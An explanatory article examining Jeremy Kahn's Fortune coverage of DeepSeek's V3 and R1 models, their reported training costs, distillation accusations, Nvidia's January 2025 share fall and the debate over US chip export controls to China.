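# Jeremy Kahn's coverage of DeepSeek and the US-China AI race

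## What did DeepSeek release, and what did Jeremy Kahn write about it?

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the American business magazine, and the lead author of its newsletter Eye on AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released AI models that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Kahn argued that investors were probably misreading the news, as were people who took it as proof that the US should stop restricting chip sales to China. He had long covered technology by then. Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* page lists eight years at Bloomberg before he returned to the magazine in 2019, and a book, *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future*, from July 2024.

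Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Bloomberg's *What is China’s DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) described the company as "just over a year old". Specialists already knew of the company. By May 2024, its V2 model had the highest score of any Chinese model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. Two later releases made DeepSeek famous. It released V3, a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with a reported training cost of under $6 million, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a "reasoning" model built on V3 to compete with OpenAI's o1.

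### The technology behind the argument

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, which means DeepSeek put their weights online for download. Weights, or parameters, are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and build it into products. DeepSeek kept the training data private, so "open source", the phrase that Kahn and most other journalists use, is imprecise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their leading models proprietary, so customers can only send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek has tilted the balance towards open source AI* that a business that picks an open model still has to pay someone to host it, but gains control and may save money. The developer of an open model finds it much harder to stop people from using it to do harm.

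The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI computing in data centres, and perhaps as much as 98% excluding the chips that cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. AI companies use GPUs for both training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, and for a leading model it occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia's lead was smaller in inference, where its competitor AMD and start-ups such as Groq claimed to run models faster and with less electricity.

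Reasoning models blur this division of labour. An ordinary LLM begins its answer straight away, while a reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check it and drop it. More steps usually produce better answers, so using more computing power at inference ("test-time compute") can achieve some of the improvement that once required training a bigger model. Kahn gave the example of a hard maths question that R1 might answer in an hour on a laptop, or within seconds on GPUs in the cloud. A laptop can run only the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, because the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far too large. But he is right that faster hardware produces answers sooner, which is what matters to a business whose customers are waiting.

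In *DeepSeek, AI agents, and avoiding a tech-created catastrophe dominated the talk*, his newsletter from the World Economic Forum in Davos, Kahn (2025) explained how DeepSeek made R1. He wrote that the company first built an experimental version called R1-Zero and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to maths and coding questions. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to imitate and did not grade its intermediate steps. R1-Zero still produced chains of thought, which Kahn called "a big deal".

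For R1 itself, the developers went back to V3 and first trained it on some examples of chain-of-thought reasoning. They rewarded it for keeping to one language as well as for correct answers. Then they added questions from other fields, had people pick out the good responses, and trained the model further on the resulting 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 ordinary answers. They also trained other models, including versions of Meta's open-weight Llama, on the same 800,000 examples, and those became reasoning models too. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

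Kahn concluded from it that any model can learn to reason from fewer than a million well-chosen samples. He also reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic thought it would now be extremely difficult to keep such skills from spreading. Someone has to produce the samples first, and DeepSeek needed a strong model of its own to do that. Once either the samples or the model is public, others no longer face that obstacle.

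### Which chips the US let China buy

In late August 2022, the US Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to customers in China (The Wire China, 2023). General rules followed in October. According to Cox in *How US efforts to restrict China from Nvidia's fastest chips may have backfired*, the purpose was to preserve an American technological edge in AI.

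The 2022 rules covered chips that combined great processing power with very fast connections to other chips. Connection speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. So Nvidia slowed the connections on the H100, the successor to the A100, and sold that version in China as the H800. In October 2023 the government dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the H800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

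| Chip | Description | Sale to China under the 2022 rules | Sale to China under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's older top chip for training | Only with a licence | Only with a licence |
| H100 | Its faster successor | Only with a licence | Only with a licence |
| H800 | H100 with slower connections, made for China | Free | Only with a licence |
| H20 | Much less processing power, still useful for inference | Not yet on the market | Free until April 2025 |

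The last entry changed because of DeepSeek's January release, or at least soon after it. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes the Commerce Department's licence requirement for the H20 as a response to the release. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion as a result. In July 2025, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip again.

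DeepSeek said it had 10,000 A100s from before the controls, a number that WFDD's *DeepSeek Shakes Up Stocks as Traders Question US Tech Valuations* traces to a 2023 interview with Liang. It also said it had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. Both purchases were lawful if they took place before the relevant rule took effect. Kahn's article of 27 January is slightly out of date in describing the H800 as a chip that Nvidia "sells in China", since those sales had been illegal without a licence for over a year.

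Kahn compared DeepSeek's chips with the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, with 100,000 H100s, and called the difference "orders of magnitude". By his own figures, Colossus had ten times as many chips as the A100s DeepSeek owned, or fifty times as many as the H800s it said it had used. The difference is somewhat larger after accounting for the speed of each chip.

### The market fall of 27 January 2025

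Nvidia's shares closed almost 17% lower on Monday 27 January. Kahn put the loss at nearly $600 billion, and Axios' *Monday's technology stories* (2025) put it at a little over that. It was the largest one-day loss of market value by any American company, according to Nusca's *DeepSeek* (2025) in Fortune Tech, the magazine's daily technology newsletter. Greg McKenna reported in the same newsletter that the chip designer Broadcom fell over 19%, the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC more than 15%, and TSMC's supplier ASML nearly 8%. Oracle, which did not sell chips, fell by roughly 15%. It was a main investor in Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that Trump had announced the week before.

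Nvidia's GPUs are among the largest costs of building an advanced model, and investors had priced Nvidia's shares on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying more of them. If DeepSeek could match o1 with a few thousand second-rate chips, investors reasoned, those companies might not need to buy more.

The timing is odd, since R1 had been available for a week and V3 for a month. Kahn's explanation was that researchers had spent the weekend trying R1 and had given it rave reviews. An Understanding AI article disputed in its title that DeepSeek was the cause at all. Kahn assumed it was, as did nearly everyone else who covered the story that day.

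In the Davos newsletter he listed three assumptions that, in the eyes of many investors, DeepSeek had overturned:

- The US is ahead of China in developing AI.
- Proprietary models are slightly better than open ones.
- Progress in AI requires huge numbers of the most advanced chips, in data centres that use as much power as a large city.

Kahn reported these three beliefs but did not say that all of them had been proved wrong. His own view, given below the list, was that the markets were "probably being overly negative", above all about Nvidia, so he disagreed with how investors had treated the last belief. A week later, he moved much closer to the investors' position on the second.

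### Kahn's articles, in order

Kahn mentioned V3's performance in Eye on AI at the turn of the year and returned to the model on 7 January 2025, at the end of an edition mostly about how businesses use AI. In that edition, *Why OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and AI skeptic Gary Marcus are both wrong*, Kahn (2025) highlighted some of the technical methods behind V3 and told readers to expect other leading labs to copy them. The edition is the oldest piece in Fortune's *DeepSeek* archive, published twenty days before the crash.

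His main article went online on 27 January, about two hours after the New York markets closed. He argued that cheaper AI could raise total demand for chips (economists call this the Jevons paradox), that it "probably still makes sense" to keep the export controls, and that DeepSeek might have understated how many chips it had.

Fortune Tech ran a shortened version the next morning. It left out the critics of the controls, whom Kahn had quoted at some length, and the whole passage on whether DeepSeek was telling the truth about its hardware. These cuts made the argument in the newsletter simpler and more confident than the one Kahn wrote.

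The Davos edition of Eye on AI came out later on 28 January. Besides the three assumptions and the account of R1's training, it covered the enthusiasm for AI agents and a panel on the risks of advanced AI. It also included comments from Jonathan Ross, the head of Groq, who told Kahn that reasoning models would need more computing power for inference and that greater efficiency would lead companies to use AI in more places. Ross's view matched some of Kahn's thinking about chips and may have been a source of it. Ross also had a commercial interest in that view, since Groq sells inference chips and planned to ship at least 400,000 of them that year.

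On 4 February Kahn wrote that open-weight models had nearly caught up with proprietary ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would struggle to hold their market share. He also wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot had failed to block any of the 50 attacks researchers used to get past its safeguards. He set out both sides of the export controls debate, this time without choosing one. A week later he covered the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he called "a fork in the road" in the headline listed on Fortune's *Machine Learning* page.

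The new limits on the H20 led Kahn to write about chips again on 22 April. In the headline of *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*, Kahn (2025) questioned whether the limits could hold China back. Nothing in his January article was as doubtful about what the controls can achieve, but the two positions are compatible, since a restriction can slow a competitor without containing it.

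Between late April and early September 2025, no headline on Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn* page concerns DeepSeek, Chinese models or chip sales to China. He wrote instead about coding tools, failed corporate AI projects and chatbots for doctors. In January 2026 Kahn (2026) was in Davos again, for the newsletter CEO Daily. In Fortune's *Last year, AI hype wowed Davos*, he recalled how R1 had punctured the excitement at the previous meeting and mentioned rumours of another DeepSeek model. On 19 May 2026, in a piece listed on Fortune's *Newsletters* page, he wrote that the White House was changing its position on AI regulation and on talks with China about AI. That piece is more relevant to his views on safety and rivalry than to DeepSeek.

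Other writers produced most of Fortune's coverage of DeepSeek. Kahn wrote two of the fifteen consecutive articles in the magazine's *DeepSeek* archive from 27 to 29 January 2025. Nicholas Gordon, its Asia editor, had profiled the company four days before the crash in *How a Chinese AI startup with a 'joke of a budget' won over experts* (Gordon, 2025), which Kahn recommended to his readers. McKenna wrote the market report, and Sharon Goldman covered the consequences for OpenAI and Anthropic in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025). Gordon and Goldman also reported on DeepSeek's later models, in August 2025 and April 2026.

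None of this is evidence of what Kahn thought, and the magazine ran conflicting headlines in a single day on the central question of whether DeepSeek threatened Nvidia. Beatrice Nolan's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia’s AI dominance* (Nolan, 2025) presented the company as a danger that morning, but by evening Kahn was explaining why it might not be one.

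## How did Kahn judge DeepSeek's claims about training costs?

In January 2025, Kahn stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply. In the same article, he suggested that the company might have misled people about its chips. Both can be true, because a company that owns many chips can train one model on a few of them. Judging either statement requires knowing why V3 needed so little computing and what DeepSeek's cost figure covers.

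### Why V3 needed so little computing

On 7 January Kahn described some of the "technical tricks" behind V3, including multi-token prediction. An LLM learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. If it also has to predict further ahead, it can learn more from the same text. Kahn wrote that V3 had to predict "the next several tokens" and that this made training much more efficient. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a more modest technique, in which the model predicted two tokens at each point, the next one and the one after it, and gives stronger performance as the aim. The second prediction takes some extra computing, so it saves money only in the sense that the developers get a better model from the same text. *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that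 developers can discard the extra part after training.

V3 is also a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on any given piece of text. Kahn described the parts as experts in "certain kinds of questions", which is the usual simplification. The model actually selects experts for each token, rather than for each question, and does so again in each of 58 layers. Nobody assigns the experts a subject. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, each of these layers selects eight of 256 experts and also uses one that handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

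This is where most of the saving comes from. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training V3 with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken 18 times as much computation. The actual reduction is smaller, because an ordinary model could match V3's performance with fewer parameters.

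Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train because the router, the component that chooses the experts, tends to overuse some of them. An expert that gets more tokens early on improves faster, so the router picks it more often, while others hardly learn anything. The experts also sit on different GPUs, so an overused one overloads its GPU while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which Kahn called "a separate bit of mathematics", to the error that training minimises. However, a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse.

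DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their output gets. Kahn wrote that DeepSeek had "dispensed with this extra step", meaning the penalty. That is nearly right, but the company kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Kahn also described the penalty's drawback as lost efficiency, whereas DeepSeek was mainly worried about lost quality.

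Kahn did not mention the methods most closely tied to DeepSeek's hardware. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster than 16-bit ones, although Patel and colleagues point out that the leading American labs had been doing this for some time. It also reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for data by having them calculate while data was in transit, and it steered tokens towards experts that were close together in the network. Epoch AI estimated that just sending every token to its experts could have taken more than 11 days over the slower network between machines. With the return trips and the second half of each training step, the exchanges alone could have lasted longer than the actual run. A company with H100s would have had less need for these data-exchange methods, since slow connections were the H800's one big handicap.

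### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) and that it used 2,048 of these chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.58 million

2.788 million ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

The figure is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek mostly used its own machines, so it was never billed that amount.

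DeepSeek openly stated that its $5.6 million figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first objected to the numbers people were citing, then added a note about this disclosure. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a model to see how much it contributes, and a lab may run many of these before it settles on a design. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries.

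### What Kahn wrote on 27 January

Kahn's main article contains no dollar figure for training. He wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that V3 and R1 appeared to rival the best American models "while having been trained at a fraction of the cost". He was more careful about the number of chips, which he attributed to DeepSeek. He called it "entirely possible" that the company had been "less than truthful" about how many of Nvidia's best chips it had and how many it had used for training. He wrote that many AI researchers doubted DeepSeek had trained V3 on only about 2,000 H800s. He also cited Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. Wang had told CNBC in Davos that, according to his information, DeepSeek had secretly got access to 50,000 H100s.

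Kahn did not connect the two passages. If DeepSeek had used far more chips for the run than it admitted, the run would probably have cost more too, and "a fraction of the cost" would also have needed a caveat. The shortened version did not mention any doubt about the chips.

The "under $6 million" figure in that newsletter was McKenna's. In Nusca's edition he put it at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing o1. The comparison is shaky because the sum covers only the final training run of V3, whereas R1 was the model that competed with o1, and developing a model involves much more than the final run.

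### Was the final run really that cheap?

Epoch AI considered it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the cost. V3's weights are public, so anyone can check its size and combine that with the number of training tokens to calculate the amount of arithmetic. In about 55 days, 2,048 H800s could in theory have done more than four times as much, so the GPUs ran at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is unspectacular. If DeepSeek had secretly used ten times as many GPU-hours, that figure would have been about 2%, implausibly low for a team this skilled. Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much, which it attributed to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

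The weak point in this check is the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, since only DeepSeek knows how much text it used. Epoch AI found the number normal for a model of this scale. Sceptics also thought V3 was too good for its computing budget, because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computing and did significantly worse on benchmarks. But Llama lacked many of V3's newer methods, and Epoch AI thought these explained the difference. Patel and colleagues were much harsher about the $6 million figure, but they did not dispute that it was the GPU cost of V3's main training stage.

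DeepSeek did not publish a training cost for R1 until September 2025. Kahn had written that researchers doubted R1 "was trained on so few chips", but DeepSeek had not yet said how many it used. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company had kept quiet because the figure would reveal more GPUs than its public account implied. The supplement to the DeepSeek-AI team's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), put the cost at $294,000. This covered 512 H800s running for about 198 hours on the experimental R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, plus the computing for some of the training examples. In January, Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million.

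| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, later stages | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

A Reuters story on CTV News wrongly gave 80 hours as R1's whole training time. Those hours account for only $82,000 of the $294,000. The story also reported that DeepSeek had admitted for the first time to owning A100s, and had used them to prepare for R1 with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. Kahn had mentioned DeepSeek's A100s eight months earlier. The $294,000 leaves out the work on the smaller model and the pay of the people who rewrote and checked examples of reasoning.

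"A fraction of the cost" is accurate if one compares final training runs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of rival models at tens of millions of dollars, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Some of DeepSeek's advantage came from being later. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three-quarters every year. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model people often compared it with, and at that rate the computing needed would more than halve in that time.

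### What DeepSeek spent in all, and on which chips

Patel and colleagues likened the $6 million to one item on a product's bill of materials that people had mistaken for the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The estimate for the servers alone is nearly 300 times the figure for V3, but this ratio overstates the model's cost because the servers were also used for High-Flyer's trading, for answering users' requests, and for research on other models. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These estimates suggest that V3 cost far more than $5.6 million to develop, but outsiders do not know how much more.

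The SemiAnalysis estimate may also explain Wang's claim. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs, Nvidia's name for the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, so most of the rest were presumably H20s, which were legal to buy at the time. They warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, "as some have claimed". Wang's number is the same size, and he may have heard a garbled version of a similar estimate.

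Even if Wang was right about DeepSeek's stock of chips, the company may have told the truth about V3. A company with 10,000 H800s can use 2,048 of them for one training run. The statements Kahn quoted, about 10,000 A100s and about training V3 on H800s, were not a full inventory. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the 2023 ban, and The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed the chips for R1 arrived before the restrictions.

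The H100s are more awkward for DeepSeek, because the US had restricted their sale to China since 2022. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, bought after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and its reply does not rule out that DeepSeek also had H100s. Kahn's suspicion about which chips DeepSeek owned has gained some support since January 2025, but his suspicion about which chips it trained on has not. The Epoch AI calculation is also evidence against any large hidden amount of computing.

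### Did DeepSeek learn from American models?

A developer can also save money by distilling someone else's model. Goldman wrote in Nusca's newsletter that DeepSeek might have used outputs from o1 to kick-start R1's reasoning. That same month, a top White House adviser accused DeepSeek of deliberately distilling OpenAI's models, according to The Sun Malaysia. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI. Kahn's article of 27 January does not mention this possibility, which bears on the cost claim at least as much as the number of chips does.

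DeepSeek partly denied training its models on OpenAI's outputs. The DeepSeek-AI team said in the Nature supplement that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but the team had not included such text on purpose. DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without such examples. That makes the denial believable, though DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's examples without needing them.

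American security agencies rejected it in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and had used the results to train both V3 and R1. They also accused five other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The agencies wrote that the six had together taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through proxies that hid where the requests came from. They accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and to companies breaking the American developers' terms of use.

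Billions of tokens would add little to the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training, but they are a lot for the later stages. DeepSeek finished R1's training on roughly 800,000 examples, which average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in all. Even a modest share of what the agencies describe could therefore have supplied much of the material that teaches a model to reason and answer well.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found that developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers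 called it one factor among several.

If the agencies are right about DeepSeek, $5.87 million is still a fair estimate of the computing cost. Distillation does not make a GPU-hour cheaper, and 95% of the money went on V3, mostly on training it on web text. The savings would be in work that DeepSeek's figures never included, such as writing good examples and running experiments to choose the training data. American companies would have paid for part of that work. "A fraction of the cost" would then describe the cost of catching up with a stronger model that is already on sale, and a developer without such a model to learn from should expect to pay more.

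## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls had failed?

Some critics took DeepSeek's success as proof that the export controls were not working, and others argued that they had backfired. Kahn quoted Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who has written a book on Chinese tech regulation. In a Financial Times op-ed the week before the crash, she called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the restrictions. With fewer good chips, Chinese researchers had to get more out of each one. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus made similar arguments on his blog on 26 January.

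Kahn thought that this view could prove shortsighted, as could investors' gloom about Nvidia. He answered the critics and the investors with a single chain of reasoning:

1. Cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for computing power rises.
2. Reasoning models give better or faster answers when they have more computing power at inference, so businesses that run them will still want advanced chips.
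3. More computing power is an advantage however efficient the models become. Kahn took this from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage's examples included running more experiments and building groups of AI agents that correct each other.
4. The controls might therefore still slow China down in using AI everywhere it would like to, which would help the US economically and perhaps militarily.

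Kahn wrote that keeping the controls probably made sense if the US regarded hindering China's progress in AI as "a national security priority". He did not argue that the US should, so he gave readers who reject that aim no reason to support the controls.

### Would cheaper AI increase the demand for chips?

The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who noticed that total consumption of a resource tended to rise when technology made its use more efficient. Kahn wrote that companies had struggled to earn a return on AI because the models were expensive to run, and that R1 was cheap enough to use in many more processes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, had posted the same idea on social media that day.

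As Kahn noted, the paradox depends on demand being fairly elastic. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.2, a price cut of 1% raises use by about 1.2%. Suppose that the computing power needed for each query falls tenfold, that the price falls with it, and that the elasticity stays the same throughout. The number of queries then grows by 10 to the power of the elasticity, while each query takes a tenth of the computing power:

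Elasticity 1.2: 10^1.2 ÷ 10 ≈ 15.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.6 times the original total

Elasticity 0.8: 10^0.8 ÷ 10 ≈ 6.3 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.6 times the original total

The break-even elasticity is 1, so Kahn's first step holds only if customers respond to a tenfold price cut with more than ten times as many queries. He gave a reason to expect this but no estimate, and he was right to write that it "may" happen.

The early signs favoured him. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported some of them in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The price of renting H100s from Amazon jumped as customers began using DeepSeek's models. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon said they would spend nearly 50% more on AI chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024, already a record year.

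Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. It reported $115.8 billion, almost three times as much, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Better models and plentiful investment would also have raised demand, so this growth does not prove that the Jevons paradox was at work. But investors who sold Nvidia's shares because they expected AI companies to need fewer chips were wrong.

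### Could R1 run on a laptop?

Kahn also wrote that R1 was "small enough to run on a laptop", where an ordinary processor does most of the computing. That was true only of the small distilled models, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, about 20 times what a well-equipped laptop has. R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

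The mistake made Kahn's case look weaker than it was. Anyone who wants to offer the full R1 to many customers needs a lot of GPUs. If a model that rivalled o1 could run on a laptop instead, restricting data-centre chip sales would do little to limit its use in China.

### What the case for controls needs besides Jevons

The Jevons paradox concerns how many chips the world buys, so it matters to Nvidia's shareholders. But it doesn't justify export controls unless a government also believes that having fewer chips limits what China can do with AI. Kahn relied on Brundage for this premise without testing it.

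Greater efficiency at first weakens the controls. If each query takes a tenth of the computing power, a Chinese company with a fixed stock of chips can answer ten times as many queries. But American companies can apply the same methods to many more chips, and DeepSeek made this easy by publishing the methods. CSIS made this point, as did *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the research organisation RAND. The controls can therefore preserve an American lead while China's abilities keep growing. That helps if the aim is to have the best models or serve the most customers, but much less if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a particular ability.

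According to CSIS, the controls cost Nvidia little and help its American customers as long as chips are in short supply, a connection Kahn did not mention. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip China could not buy went to someone else, usually an American company. Larry Ellison of Oracle recalled a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Jensen Huang for more GPUs.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

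Two days after Kahn's article, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) gave a fuller version of Zhang's argument. It argued that companies with almost unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to. Brookings expected China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it both the chips and the efficient methods. It concluded that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

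DeepSeek did work hard on moving data between GPUs because the H800's connections were slow, and CSIS agreed that the controls had pushed the company towards this kind of research. But CSIS disputed that the controls had made China more efficient overall, since every leading AI company was already trying to cut its computing costs and DeepSeek's gains were in line with the existing trend. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had been obsessed with fast computing for its trading business before the controls existed. RAND argued that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

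CSIS also thought the critics should have compared China's progress with what it would have been if China could buy as many chips as it liked. CSIS considered it entirely possible that China would already be ahead of the US without the controls. This dispute is so hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

The best evidence against the idea that the controls backfired comes from DeepSeek's founder. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in July 2024. The problem, he said, was the bans on advanced chips. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. His remarks show that the controls hurt DeepSeek, though evidently not enough to stop it from releasing R1 six months later. After the release, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed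 cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone. If so, the shortage affected the *use* of AI, as Kahn had suggested.

DeepSeek's success was also a poor test of strict controls, because the company had trained V3 on H800s, which the weak rules of 2022 had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. According to CSIS, American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the connections of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses on it, which is how it made the A800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. RAND argued that if the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

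### How big is the gap, and how many chips leak through?

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The American chips were also faster on average. More than half of China's chips were models Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, and most of the rest came from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, equal to around 5 million H100s. Everyone else, including all Chinese companies, owns less than 30%.

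This is a large gap, but Harithas did not think national totals were decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one of its labs to keep up. He judged that it could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs, and might keep pace as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He expected concentrating chips in this way to stop working around 2030, when a single leading model might require millions of them. On this view, the controls do little to stop China's best lab in the short run and have their main effect later.

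Harithas left smuggled chips out of his count. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could buy H800s legally. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Before inspections, some smugglers copied serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

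AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much larger total. SemiAnalysis counted more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China by late 2026. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show who has the chips, but even half as many would be a serious leak.

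Kahn wrote that if DeepSeek had secretly obtained H100s, as Alexandr Wang claimed, the problem would be how the controls were implemented, not the policy itself. That was reasonable in January 2025, when the stricter rules were only fifteen months old, but it becomes less convincing the longer large-scale smuggling continues. A government has to consider how well it can enforce a policy when choosing it, and chips are small, valuable and easy to resell.

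### What the US allows now

Since January 2025, the US has become more willing to sell chips to China and less willing to let Chinese companies rent them abroad. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

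On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must certify that there is enough supply in the US, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check who will use them, including remotely. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so Chinese companies might now be able to buy, with US approval, a better chip than the H100s Wang had accused DeepSeek of hiding a year earlier.

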